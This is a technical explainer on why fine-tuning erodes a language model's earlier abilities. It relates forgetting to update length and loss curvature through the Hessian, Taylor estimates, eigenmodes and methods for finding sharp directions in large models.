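# Why fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier abilities: loss curvature and the direction of the update

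## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the shape of the loss

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on narrower data after its general training. Companies and researchers use it to give a model a speciality, a tone or a set of rules to follow, but it often damages abilities unrelated to the new data. In a drastic case reported in *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion adjustable numbers, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Accuracy on medical questions held back from training rose from 63.1% to 75.3%. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and from 53.2% to 26.4% on Math-500, a harder mathematics test.

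The damage was selective. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 75.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and from 86.4% to 91.4% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. When Abro and Tahir applied the same recipe to WikiQA, a set of questions with candidate answers, GSM8K accuracy rose slightly to 94.2%, while accuracy on a trivia test dropped by about 12 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the runs differ in length because the two datasets differ in size. Still, the difference between a 92-point drop on GSM8K and a one-point gain needs explaining.

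### What training changes

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the loss rises by 0.5, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right tokens falls to about 61% of what it was.

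The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of text and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change. Pretraining repeats such steps over general text, four trillion tokens of it for the open model OLMo-2-1B. The pretraining loss is the average loss on text of that kind. The update Δ is the total change that fine-tuning later makes to the weights, calculated as the weights afterwards minus the weights before.

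Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, as in the medical run above. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a procedure scores them, and the training steps make high-scoring answers more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update and works with either method. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an 8,192 by 3,072 matrix, such as one in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 180,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

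### A valley in two weights

Suppose a model has a single weight, which pretraining has brought to the bottom of a parabolic loss curve. Moving the weight a distance w from the bottom raises the loss by ½aw², where a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. The slope at the bottom is zero for any value of a, so predicting how much a move will raise the loss requires the curvature. With a = 1, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. With a = 100, the same move raises it by 0.5. In either case, doubling the move quadruples the rise.

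Suppose there are two weights, x and y, and the loss rises by ½(100x² + y²) from its minimum. This surface is a valley, steep in the x direction and almost level in the y direction. Moving 0.1 from the minimum across the valley raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the same distance along it raises the loss by 0.005, a hundredth as much. A move along the valley would have to be a full unit long to raise the loss by 0.5.

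The steep and shallow directions of a real valley seldom line up with single weights. If this valley is rotated by 45 degrees, the steep direction raises both weights together, and the shallow one raises one weight while lowering the other. Moving either weight alone by 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.25. Someone who tested the weights one at a time would conclude that they matter equally, and would miss the hundredfold difference between the steep and shallow directions.

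The Hessian, written H, records all of this in a table of the second derivatives of the pretraining loss, which measure how fast the slope in each weight changes as that weight, or any other, moves. For the turned valley, H is a two-by-two matrix with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. Its eigenvectors point along the valley's axes, and its eigenvalues, 100 and 1, are the curvatures along those axes. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called an eigenmode. Directions with large eigenvalues are sharp, and those with eigenvalues near zero are flat. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe the loss landscape of language models in the same way, with a sharp valley direction and a flat river direction.

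Most updates do not follow a single axis, so it is useful to measure the loss's curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new. This directional curvature is ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of the update Δ. In the example, it can be anywhere from 1 to 100, depending on the update's direction.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. On the one-weight parabola, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If η exceeds 2/a, each step ends farther from the bottom than it started. With many weights, the largest eigenvalue sets the limit because the steps first diverge along the sharpest direction.

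For a model with four billion weights, the Hessian would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out. The weight matrices themselves provide a set of directions that is easier to compute. A layer's matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and the singular value decomposition splits that operation into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a gain (its singular value). The channels with the largest gains are the matrix's principal singular directions.

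The singular vectors of a weight matrix are different from the sharp directions of the Hessian, although both come as ranked lists of vectors. For the 8,192-by-3,072 matrix, an input singular vector has 3,072 entries and describes a pattern in what the layer receives. A Hessian eigenvector for that matrix alone would have 25 million entries and describes a way of changing the weights. Singular vectors depend only on the matrix, whereas the Hessian also depends on the text and the rest of the network. A channel with a high gain can therefore be safe to alter if ordinary text rarely sends anything through it. Decomposing the update Δ in the same way, matrix by matrix, shows how the change is built but not how much it raises the loss.

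### Two senses of forgetting

Forgetting can mean that the pretraining loss has risen, or that the model now fails at something it could do before. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) uses the rise in pretraining loss as a stand-in for lost general knowledge. Abro and Tahir count failed abilities. Curvature describes the loss, but people who deploy a model usually care about its abilities.

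A model could lose its ability to solve arithmetic word problems while its pretraining loss barely changed, because that loss is an average over every kind of text and such problems are a tiny share of it. Test scores can also hide forgetting, because questions the model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on instruction data for only 200 steps. Its accuracy on ARC's harder questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it changed its answer on 32.8% of them. Some of those changes may have swapped one wrong answer for another, but the two-point drop still greatly understates how much the model changed.

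A collapsed score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. GSM8K counts an answer as correct only if the number matches, and a model drilled on four-way multiple choice might fail partly because it answers in the wrong format. Researchers found a similar problem in much smaller networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but could relearn it very quickly, which suggests that they had retained much of it. Other networks had lost more of what they had learned.

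### An old problem with a new setting

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen first described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. According to French, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list gradually, so the result troubled psychologists who used such networks as models of memory. The suspected cause was that the network stored all its knowledge in one shared set of weights, but this sharing also allowed it to generalize.

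French already described the problem in terms of a landscape. Learning the new sums moves the network to a new point in weight space, and he wrote of "weight cliffs", places where a short move wrecks what the network learned before. He thought forgetting would not be a problem if the landscape varied smoothly and predictably, but that seems too hopeful. The two-weight valley is smooth and predictable, and a short step in the wrong direction still raises the loss a lot.

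In 1989 a researcher could go back and train on both sets of sums together. Today one developer pretrains a base model at great cost, often on unreleased data, and many other people adapt the model. Each adaptation can damage a different ability, and the people doing it may test only the task they care about. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and ran nine unrelated tests each time. In 13 of the 14 cases, the score on at least one test fell by three points or more, and gains on other tests often hid the drop in the average score.

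### More training, more forgetting?

The usual first explanation is that a model forgets more the longer it is trained on new data, and there is good evidence for this. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256 and measured how far its predictions on encyclopedia text drifted from the original model's, which is close to the first sense of forgetting. The drift grew as a power law in the number of steps and in the number of weights trained.

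Bethune and colleagues fitted a similar law to the pretraining loss itself, across models from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. When no pretraining data goes back into the mix (a practice known as replay), the law reads

rise in pretraining loss = A · D^β / N^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and N is the number of weights. More data means more forgetting, and a larger model means less. The fit is close, typically within about half a percent of the loss.

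But A, α, β and E differ for every kind of text. For a model with 109 million weights fine-tuned on 9 million tokens of new data, the fitted law gives a rise of roughly 0.56 for DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems, and roughly 0.12 for English Wikipedia. Increasing the new data from 300,000 to 30 million tokens multiplies the data-dependent part of the rise by about 7.6 for the mathematics and 1.6 for Wikipedia. Bethune and colleagues observe that text unlike the pretraining data does more harm, which is a useful rule of thumb but does not explain how such text changes the weights. Their comparison also does not hold training time fixed, because they stopped each run where its loss on held-out target text was lowest.

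Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B on the same medical questions, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6%, and its largest drop on any of the nine tests was 3.6 points. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate a cause. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment that fine-tunes successive checkpoints from one pretraining run for the same number of steps. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. For SmolLM, forgetting jumped at the point in pretraining where the learning rate had begun to fall and the loss had become sharper.

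Using a larger model doesn't reliably reduce forgetting either. *RL's Razor* (2025) mainly argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than SFT, but it also includes SFT runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models began with better general abilities, but the trade-off between new accuracy and old abilities stayed the same. This is in tension with the law of Bethune and colleagues, in which larger models forget less, though that law concerns pretraining loss in much smaller models.

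Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that the rise in pretraining loss from a small update depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature of the loss in that direction. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore differ because one moved the weights farther or moved them in a sharper direction, and which of these happened cannot be determined from the number of steps or tokens. It is unknown for the medical Qwen model, since Abro and Tahir measured neither its pretraining loss nor its curvature. They did find that deleting part of the update brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 81.6% while medical accuracy stayed at 75.5%, so the model did not have to lose arithmetic ability to learn medicine.

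## Estimating the loss increase from the Hessian

The idea that forgetting depends on distance and curvature comes from the second-order Taylor expansion. The expansion uses only the loss along one straight line, so the derivation is the same for four billion weights as for two.

### The loss along one line

Let θ be the weights after pretraining and L(θ) the pretraining loss at θ. Fine-tuning moves the weights to θ + Δ. For t from 0 to 1, let φ(t) = L(θ + tΔ) be the pretraining loss along the straight line between these points. The actual training path is more winding, but the rise in pretraining loss depends only on the two endpoints.

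At the start of the line, φ has slope gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of the pretraining loss at θ. This is each weight's slope times the distance that weight moves, added over all the weights. The curvature of φ at the start is ΔᵀHΔ, which multiplies every entry of the Hessian by the movements of the two weights it relates and adds up the results. If the curvature stays constant along the line, φ is a parabola. In general the rise is approximately

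L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The ½ appears because curvature changes the slope gradually. If the slope starts at zero, it reaches ΔᵀHΔ only at the end of the line, so its average is half that.

Watts and colleagues drop the gradient term, on the grounds that a long pretraining run leaves the gradient small. This leaves ½ΔᵀHΔ. In terms of the directional curvature κ, the same estimate is

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

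where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update.

### When the gradient matters

Pretraining usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. In *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, Shu, Mu and Dai (2026) bound the gradient term they drop. If the gradient has length at most ε, that term is at most ε‖Δ‖ for an update Δ. The curvature term exceeds this bound once the update is longer than 2ε/κ, where κ is the curvature in the direction of the update. With ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.0002 when the curvature is 100 and 2 when it is 0.01. A gradient small enough to ignore in sharp directions can therefore outweigh the curvature term in flat ones.

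The gradient also depends on the data. Pretraining brings the average gradient over the whole text mixture close to zero, but the gradient on one part of it, such as arithmetic problems, can still be nonzero if the rest of the mixture cancels it out. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore drops the gradient term only on the condition that the base model is already locally optimal on the ability to be preserved. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) keeps the term, and its upper bound on forgetting depends partly on how well the gradients of the old and new losses align. If they point the same way, fine-tuning can lower the pretraining loss.

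*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) derives a condition under which a linear model gets better at its first task by learning a second, positively correlated one. The first task's error curves upward in every direction, so the improvement must come from the gradient term. Noise and limited data had left the first solution short of the true optimum, and training on the second task happened to move it closer.

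For single facts, the slope matters even when the average gradient is zero. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, followed 64 facts per model and measured each one's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. They changed the LoRA weights slightly in several directions and predicted the changes in margin from slopes alone. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. But five forecasts of forgetting built on the same linear model failed on new data. In the smallest model, erasing a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model. A quadratic estimate could fail in the same way, because it is also a local approximation around the old weights.

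### Adding up the eigenmodes

The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular to one another and together span the whole weight space. Any update is then a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where cᵢ is the distance it moves along vᵢ. Multiplying vᵢ by H only stretches it by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so the products of different eigenvectors vanish and the estimate becomes

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

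The squares c₁², c₂², … add up to the squared length of Δ. The directional curvature is therefore an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared length that lies along its eigenvector.

Suppose a model has three weights and its Hessian has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01.

| Move | Length | Directional curvature | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the sharpest direction | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 |
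| Along the middle direction | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Along the flattest direction | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Along the flattest direction | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| A tenth of the squared length in the sharpest direction, the rest in the flattest | 0.1 | 10.009 | 0.050045 |

The long move along the flattest direction covers ten times the distance of the short sharp one but raises the loss by only a hundredth as much. In the mixed move, the sharp part adds 0.05 to the loss and the flat part adds 0.000045, so a tenth of the squared length causes over 99.9% of the rise, even though the update is about 72 degrees away from the sharpest direction. The two parts would contribute equally only if the sharp part made up about one ten-thousandth of the squared length. Knowing that 90% of an update lies in flat directions therefore gives little assurance that the loss increase will be small unless we also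 know the curvature along the other 10%.

### Two updates in succession

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone has already fine-tuned. If the first update is Δ₁ and the second Δ₂, the estimate for both together is

½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The last term can make the total loss increase larger or smaller than the sum of the separate increases. In the turned valley from the previous section, raising either weight by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.25. Raising both weights raises it by 1.0, twice the sum of the separate increases, while raising one and lowering the other raises it by only 0.01. The two weight changes are perpendicular in both cases, so keeping a new update perpendicular to an old one does not ensure that their loss increases simply add up. They do so only when Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ is zero.

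The extra term is a gradient term. The first update changes the gradient of the old loss from zero to HΔ₁, so the second update starts on a slope. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for a long sequence of tasks, with one Hessian for each old task. If each solution is a minimum for its own task and no earlier update caused forgetting, the formula reduces to the curvature term alone. Average forgetting over the old tasks then cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the new update stays in directions where all the old losses are exactly flat.

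To estimate how far a chat model has drifted from its base model after another round of fine-tuning, one should therefore apply the formula to the sum of the updates. The loss increase estimated from the latest update alone can be too high or too low.

### Random directions and negative eigenvalues

If an update points in a random direction, its squared length spreads evenly, on average, over all d eigenmodes. Its expected directional curvature is then the plain average of the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the trace of H, written tr(H), which is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the expected rise is

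½ × ‖Δ‖² × tr(H)/d

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight raises the quadratic part of the loss by ½σ²tr(H) on average, where H is the Hessian. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives this expression.

With the three eigenvalues above, the average curvature is 33.67, so a random move of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.17 on average. When sharp directions are rare, a random move raises the loss far less than a move of the same length along one of them. For example, if a model has a billion weights, with curvature 100 along a thousand eigenvectors and zero along the rest, the average curvature is 0.0001. By the formula, a random move of length 1 then raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while a move of length 1 along a sharp direction raises it by 50. A model that withstands random noise may still be fragile under fine-tuning,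 because the gradients on the fine-tuning data determine the direction of the update.

Shu and colleagues compare a gradient step with a partly randomized step that has the same squared length on average and uses no information about H. The gradient step does more damage on average than the randomized one if the curvature along the gradient exceeds tr(H)/d, and less if the curvature is below that value. The randomized step also produces less learning, because in a large model with few random probes, only a tiny fraction of its length is along the gradient.

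So far every eigenvalue has been zero or positive, as they must be at a true minimum. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward along its eigenvector. If the slope there is zero, a short move in either direction along the eigenvector lowers the pretraining loss, and that part of the update adds a negative term to the formula's estimate. Negative terms can cancel positive ones. An update with half its squared length at curvature 1 and half at curvature −1 has a directional curvature of zero, although neither direction is flat. The formula also fails over long distances. At curvature −1, it predicts that a move of length 3 will lower the loss by 4.5, but Watts and colleagues trained small models whose loss was only about 3.4, and this kind of loss cannot fall below zero.

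### From a worst-case bound to a stored approximation

The directional curvature is an average of eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, λmax. The estimated rise in loss is therefore at most ½λmax‖Δ‖². In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this limit to explain why the way a network learns its first task affects how well it remembers that task. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, rotating the images or shuffling their pixels to make each new task.

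To reach wide, flat minima, they combined small batches, a high learning rate that later decayed, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On shuffled digits, their score for forgetting the first task was 1.6 when they used these settings for both tasks and 19.4 when they used them for neither. Using them only for the first task gave 4.8, and only for the second gave 12.5. The first task's settings mattered more, as one would expect if the curvature around the old solution controls the damage. But the same settings also tend to keep weights small and solutions close together, so the comparison does not isolate curvature. Across many settings, forgetting correlated strongly with λmax‖Δ‖², which includes both curvature and the distance between solutions.

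An update reaches the limit only if it points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the direction of the second task's update doesn't depend on the first task, so it can be treated as random relative to the first task's eigenvectors. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given one. The limit will then usually be far above the actual loss increase, and the trace should predict forgetting better than λmax. This argument assumes that the tasks have little in common. Fine-tuning on text shares words, grammar and internal features with pretraining, so there is no strong reason to expect its direction to be random.

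*Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2021) uses the expansion to give a general account of how to train without the old data. After each task, the learner stores a quadratic approximation of that task's loss, then minimizes it together with the loss on the next task. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, is a special case that keeps only an approximation of the Hessian's diagonal.

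Yin and colleagues trace the error to an inaccurate Hessian, a long distance between solutions and large third derivatives, which make the curvature change along the way. Suppose the Hessian one uses is off by at most δ in any direction, and the true Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. The estimate of the curvature's contribution is then wrong by at most

½δ‖Δ‖² + M‖Δ‖³/6

Even with a perfect Hessian (δ = 0), the second part can be large relative to the estimate in flat directions. With M = 1, the possible error equals the estimate at a length of 300 in a direction of curvature 100, but at a length of only 0.03 in a direction of curvature 0.01. The table's figure of 0.005 for the long flat move is therefore reliable only if the loss stays very close to a parabola along the whole unit of distance.

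Their experiments show how much the quality of the Hessian approximation can matter. They trained networks on 20 versions of the shuffled-digit task, with 32 passes over the data for each. Elastic weight consolidation reached an average accuracy of 56.9% over all the tasks. A more detailed approximation, which includes interactions between weights, reached 96.0%, close to the 96.8% of a network trained on all the tasks at once. On rotated digits, the two methods reached 62.4% and 81.9%, compared with 97.2% for joint training. The more detailed approximation took about five times as long to compute.

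In the turned valley, the two diagonal entries of H are equal, so a diagonal approximation predicts the same loss increase for equal steps in the steep and shallow directions.

Longer training could also make the results worse. On a sequence of photograph-classification tasks, accuracy with even the detailed approximation fell from 59.9% with 32 passes per task to 53.1% with 128, which is consistent with a stored parabola becoming less reliable as the weights move away from where it was computed. Both groups justified the parabola with evidence that networks with many spare weights have an almost convex loss near a minimum. Their networks were small classifiers, so the same may not hold for a language model.

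### Bounds for a restricted set of updates

Some fine-tuning methods restrict the directions in which the weights can move. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) introduces one such method and derives bounds for any linear set S of permitted updates. A set is linear if scaling a permitted update, or adding two of them, gives another permitted update. The updates permitted by ordinary LoRA don't form a linear set, because two matrices of rank 16 can add up to one of rank 32. Freezing one of LoRA's two thin matrices makes the set linear.

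The restricted curvature λ(S) is the largest directional curvature of any update in S. By the same argument as for λmax, the worst rise in old loss from a permitted update of length at most r satisfies

worst-case forgetting ≤ ½λ(S)r² + an error of order r³

In the example with three eigenvalues, the limit for r = 0.1 falls from 0.5 to 0.005 if S excludes the sharpest direction.

Computing λ(S) takes a Hessian and old data, so Cosentino relates it to something simpler, the change in the network's outputs. For a language model, the outputs are the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. Let ε(S) be the largest root-mean-square change in outputs on old inputs, per unit of update length, that any direction in S produces to first order. (This ε is unrelated to the leftover gradient above.) Then

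λ(S) ≤ βε(S)²

where β is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change. For the usual next-token loss, β = ½. Together the two inequalities limit the worst rise to ¼ε(S)²r², apart from the error of order r³. If a permitted update of unit length changes the outputs by at most 2, one of length 0.1 raises the old loss by at most about 0.01.

Both inequalities assume a negligible gradient. The second also drops the residual part of the Hessian H, which multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs by the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. It keeps the Gauss–Newton part, which combines the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights with the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual is zero if the model fits the old data perfectly, or if its probabilities match the true frequencies in every context, but real models meet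 neither condition exactly.

Cosentino checked this on a small digit classifier along 1,890 directions. For generic and LoRA directions, the Gauss–Newton part was typically about 0.3% the size of the total curvature, and the residual was about 350 times as large as the Gauss–Newton part. For the directions that PLATE permits, the figures were 5% and 21 times. The residual, which the proof drops, was therefore the larger term in every group. The inequality might still hold numerically, since β = ½ greatly overstates the curvature where a model is confident, but the proof does not guarantee it. Cosentino treats the inequality as a design principle, but this measurement gives little support even for that use in generic and LoRA directions.

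There is also a lower bound. Suppose that in every layer the change in the weight matrix gives zero when multiplied by each input the layer receives from old data. The outputs on that data then stay exactly the same, however large the update, and the model forgets none of it. In practice the protection is approximate and ε(S) is above zero. Cosentino assumes that the curvature along every permitted update is at least μ times the mean squared change in outputs, for some positive μ. It follows that S contains an update of length r with

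forgetting ≥ ½με(S)²r² − an error of order r³

Suppose S contains a single direction that was meant to be the flattest in the example but is tilted slightly toward the sharpest, which accounts for 1% of its squared length. Its curvature is then about 1.01 instead of 0.01, and a move of length 0.1 along it raises the loss by about 0.005, a hundred times the increase along the flattest direction.

The assumption behind this lower bound can fail. Adding the same number to all of a language model's output scores changes the outputs but not the probabilities, so the loss stays the same. If S contains an update that does only this, no positive μ exists. When the assumption holds, the bound describes the worst permitted update, and a particular run may take a harmless one. The bound still implies that restricting training to an approximately protected set cannot by itself guarantee zero forgetting.

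### The choice of units

The largest eigenvalue depends on the units of the weights, a problem Watts and colleagues note for sharpness measures in general. If the loss is the valley ½(100x² + y²), replacing x with u = 10x turns it into a round bowl, ½(u² + y²). The largest eigenvalue drops from 100 to 1, although the model is the same. A move of 0.1 in x from the minimum is a move of 1 in u, and the loss rises by 0.5 whichever variable is used.

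This holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates. If θ = Az, the update in the new coordinates is A⁻¹Δ and the Hessian is AᵀHA. Multiplying them out, the factors of A cancel:

(A⁻¹Δ)ᵀ(AᵀHA)(A⁻¹Δ) = ΔᵀHΔ

Rescaling the weight coordinates changes both the length of the update and the curvature along it, but not the product of the squared length and the curvature. Separating the loss increase into length and curvature is therefore meaningful only in a stated set of coordinates, and a difference between two models' largest Hessian eigenvalues may partly reflect how their weights are scaled.

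Many language models multiply a layer's inputs by a learned list of scales before applying the weight matrix, so only the product of a scale γ and a weight w affects the result. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) works out the Hessian for a simplified model of this kind. If the loss is ½(γw − 1)², every pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and the Hessian's eigenvalues at any such pair are 0 and γ² + w². The larger eigenvalue is 2 when γ = w = 1 and about 100 when γ = 10 and w = 0.1, even though the function is the same.

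The trace has the same weakness, and so does any test that adds equal noise to every weight. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) points out that equal noise ignores differences in weight size between layers. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) includes measures that disturb each weight in proportion to its size, which removes the effect of rescalings like the one above.

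The cancellation is exact only for linear changes. Replacing a single weight with the product γw is nonlinear, so it adds to the Hessian a term proportional to the gradient. That term vanishes where the gradient is zero, which is another reason the estimate is cleanest at a minimum.

For a given update, the formula gives the same loss increase in any linear coordinates, but training may produce a different update when the coordinates change. In the example with scales, one small gradient step changes the product γw by an amount proportional to γ² + w². At the same learning rate, the step therefore changes the function of the network with γ = 10 and w = 0.1 about 50 times as much as that of the network with γ = w = 1.

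## Finding sharp directions in a large model

The estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ uses the Hessian H only through the product HΔ, a list with one number per weight, which software can compute without building H. The whole Hessian is too large to store even for one layer. *Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2020) puts the Hessian of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs at 4 terabytes. For the 8,192-by-3,072 matrix in Llama-3.2-3B, it would take about 2.5 petabytes, without counting that matrix's interactions with the rest of the model.

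### Multiplying by the Hessian

HΔ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along Δ. To compute Hv for any direction v, a program takes the gradient g on some pretraining text, forms the number gᵀv and differentiates it with respect to the weights. This takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The dot product of Δ and HΔ, divided by the squared length of Δ, is the exact directional curvature for that text at the old weights. The remaining error comes from the choice of text and from changes in curvature as the weights move along Δ.

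A simpler program computes the gradient at two nearby points and takes the difference:

Hv ≈ (g(θ + hv) − g(θ − hv)) / 2h

If the step size h is too large, the curvature changes along the step and biases the estimate, but if h is too small, rounding errors dominate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a much smaller change to a weight of that size is rounded away. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) works out step sizes that keep both errors small in large language models.

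Anyone with a finished update and some old text can measure the loss on that text before and after the update without computing any curvature. The curvature along the update is still worth computing because it shows whether the weights moved far or in a sharp direction. Summing the products of Δ and HΔ separately for each matrix also shows which matrices contribute most. The trace and largest eigenvalue of H can't replace this curvature because, as Watts and colleagues point out, a training recipe can lower either of them without lowering the curvature in the fine-tuning direction.

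### Searching for the top eigenmodes

We don't know Δ before fine-tuning, so a list of the sharp directions would help. Lanczos iteration builds one from repeated Hessian–vector products. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses the following version.

1. Pick a random direction q₁ of length 1, compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁.
2. Subtract from Hq₁ its part along q₁. Record the length of the remainder as β₁, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get q₂.
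3. Repeat with the newest direction, each time subtracting the parts along all the earlier ones.
4. After m rounds, write the α's on the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix and the β's on either side of it. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate eigenvalues of H, and its eigenvectors show how to combine the q's into approximate eigenvectors of H.

The three-weight example has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. If Lanczos starts from an equal mix of the three eigenvectors, its estimates after two Hessian-vector products are 99.995 and 0.5. The first is almost exactly the sharp eigenvalue, while the second falls between the two flat ones. In a large model, Lanczos also finds the sharpest directions before it can separate the flat ones.

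Memory is the main constraint. For a model with four billion weights, storing a hundred directions at four bytes per number takes 1.6 terabytes. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports that storing them in bfloat16, which halves this, still gives stable results if the α's and β's are kept in full precision. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced software that splits the work among several GPUs in one machine, and applied it to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. By February 2026, *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* had extended the method to more than 100 billion weights.

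Finding sharp directions by iteration is still awkward in a large model. Kalra and colleagues note that the fast attention code in modern training systems often has no second derivatives, and that the iteration can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may fail to converge. The two-gradient formula doesn't need second derivatives, but it doesn't reduce the number of products. A hundred eigenmodes also cover only a tiny part of a space with billions of dimensions. If most of the update's length lies outside them, only the product HΔ can show how much that part adds to the loss.

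### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues propose a measure that needs only forward passes, which evaluate the loss without computing gradients. A training step with direction d and learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηd. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η at which the step raises the loss, and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c.

The search for η_c starts from a guess and doubles it until the loss exceeds its starting value, or halves it until the loss falls below that value. η_c then lies between the last two values tried. The search repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains η_c, until the two ends agree to within one part in 16. During training, each search can start from the previous answer, and five or six forward passes are usually enough.

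On the valley ½(100x² + y²), suppose the weights are at x = 0.1 and y = 1 and d is the gradient. The search tries step sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, then 0.03, 0.025, 0.0225 and 0.02125. After these seven evaluations, it gives η_c ≈ 0.0206 and a critical sharpness of 97, compared with the exact value of 99.

If the loss is a parabola along d, critical sharpness equals dᵀHd divided by dᵀg. For a plain gradient step, d = g, so critical sharpness equals the directional curvature. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's step, so the divisor is no longer the squared length of d and the two measures differ. Critical sharpness also doesn't always follow the largest eigenvalue. In a small image classifier trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue climbed steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost level and then jumped. In a language model with about 100 million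 weights, critical sharpness did follow the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in Adam's rescaled coordinates.

Kalra and colleagues used this tool to measure public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose through the rest of the four trillion tokens and through mid-training, a further 50 billion tokens of selected text. They had no record of the optimizer's internal state, so they rebuilt it by running Adam's averages for 100 steps without updating the weights. Their batches were also about 60 times smaller than the original ones. Both differences make the measured values less reliable than the trend.

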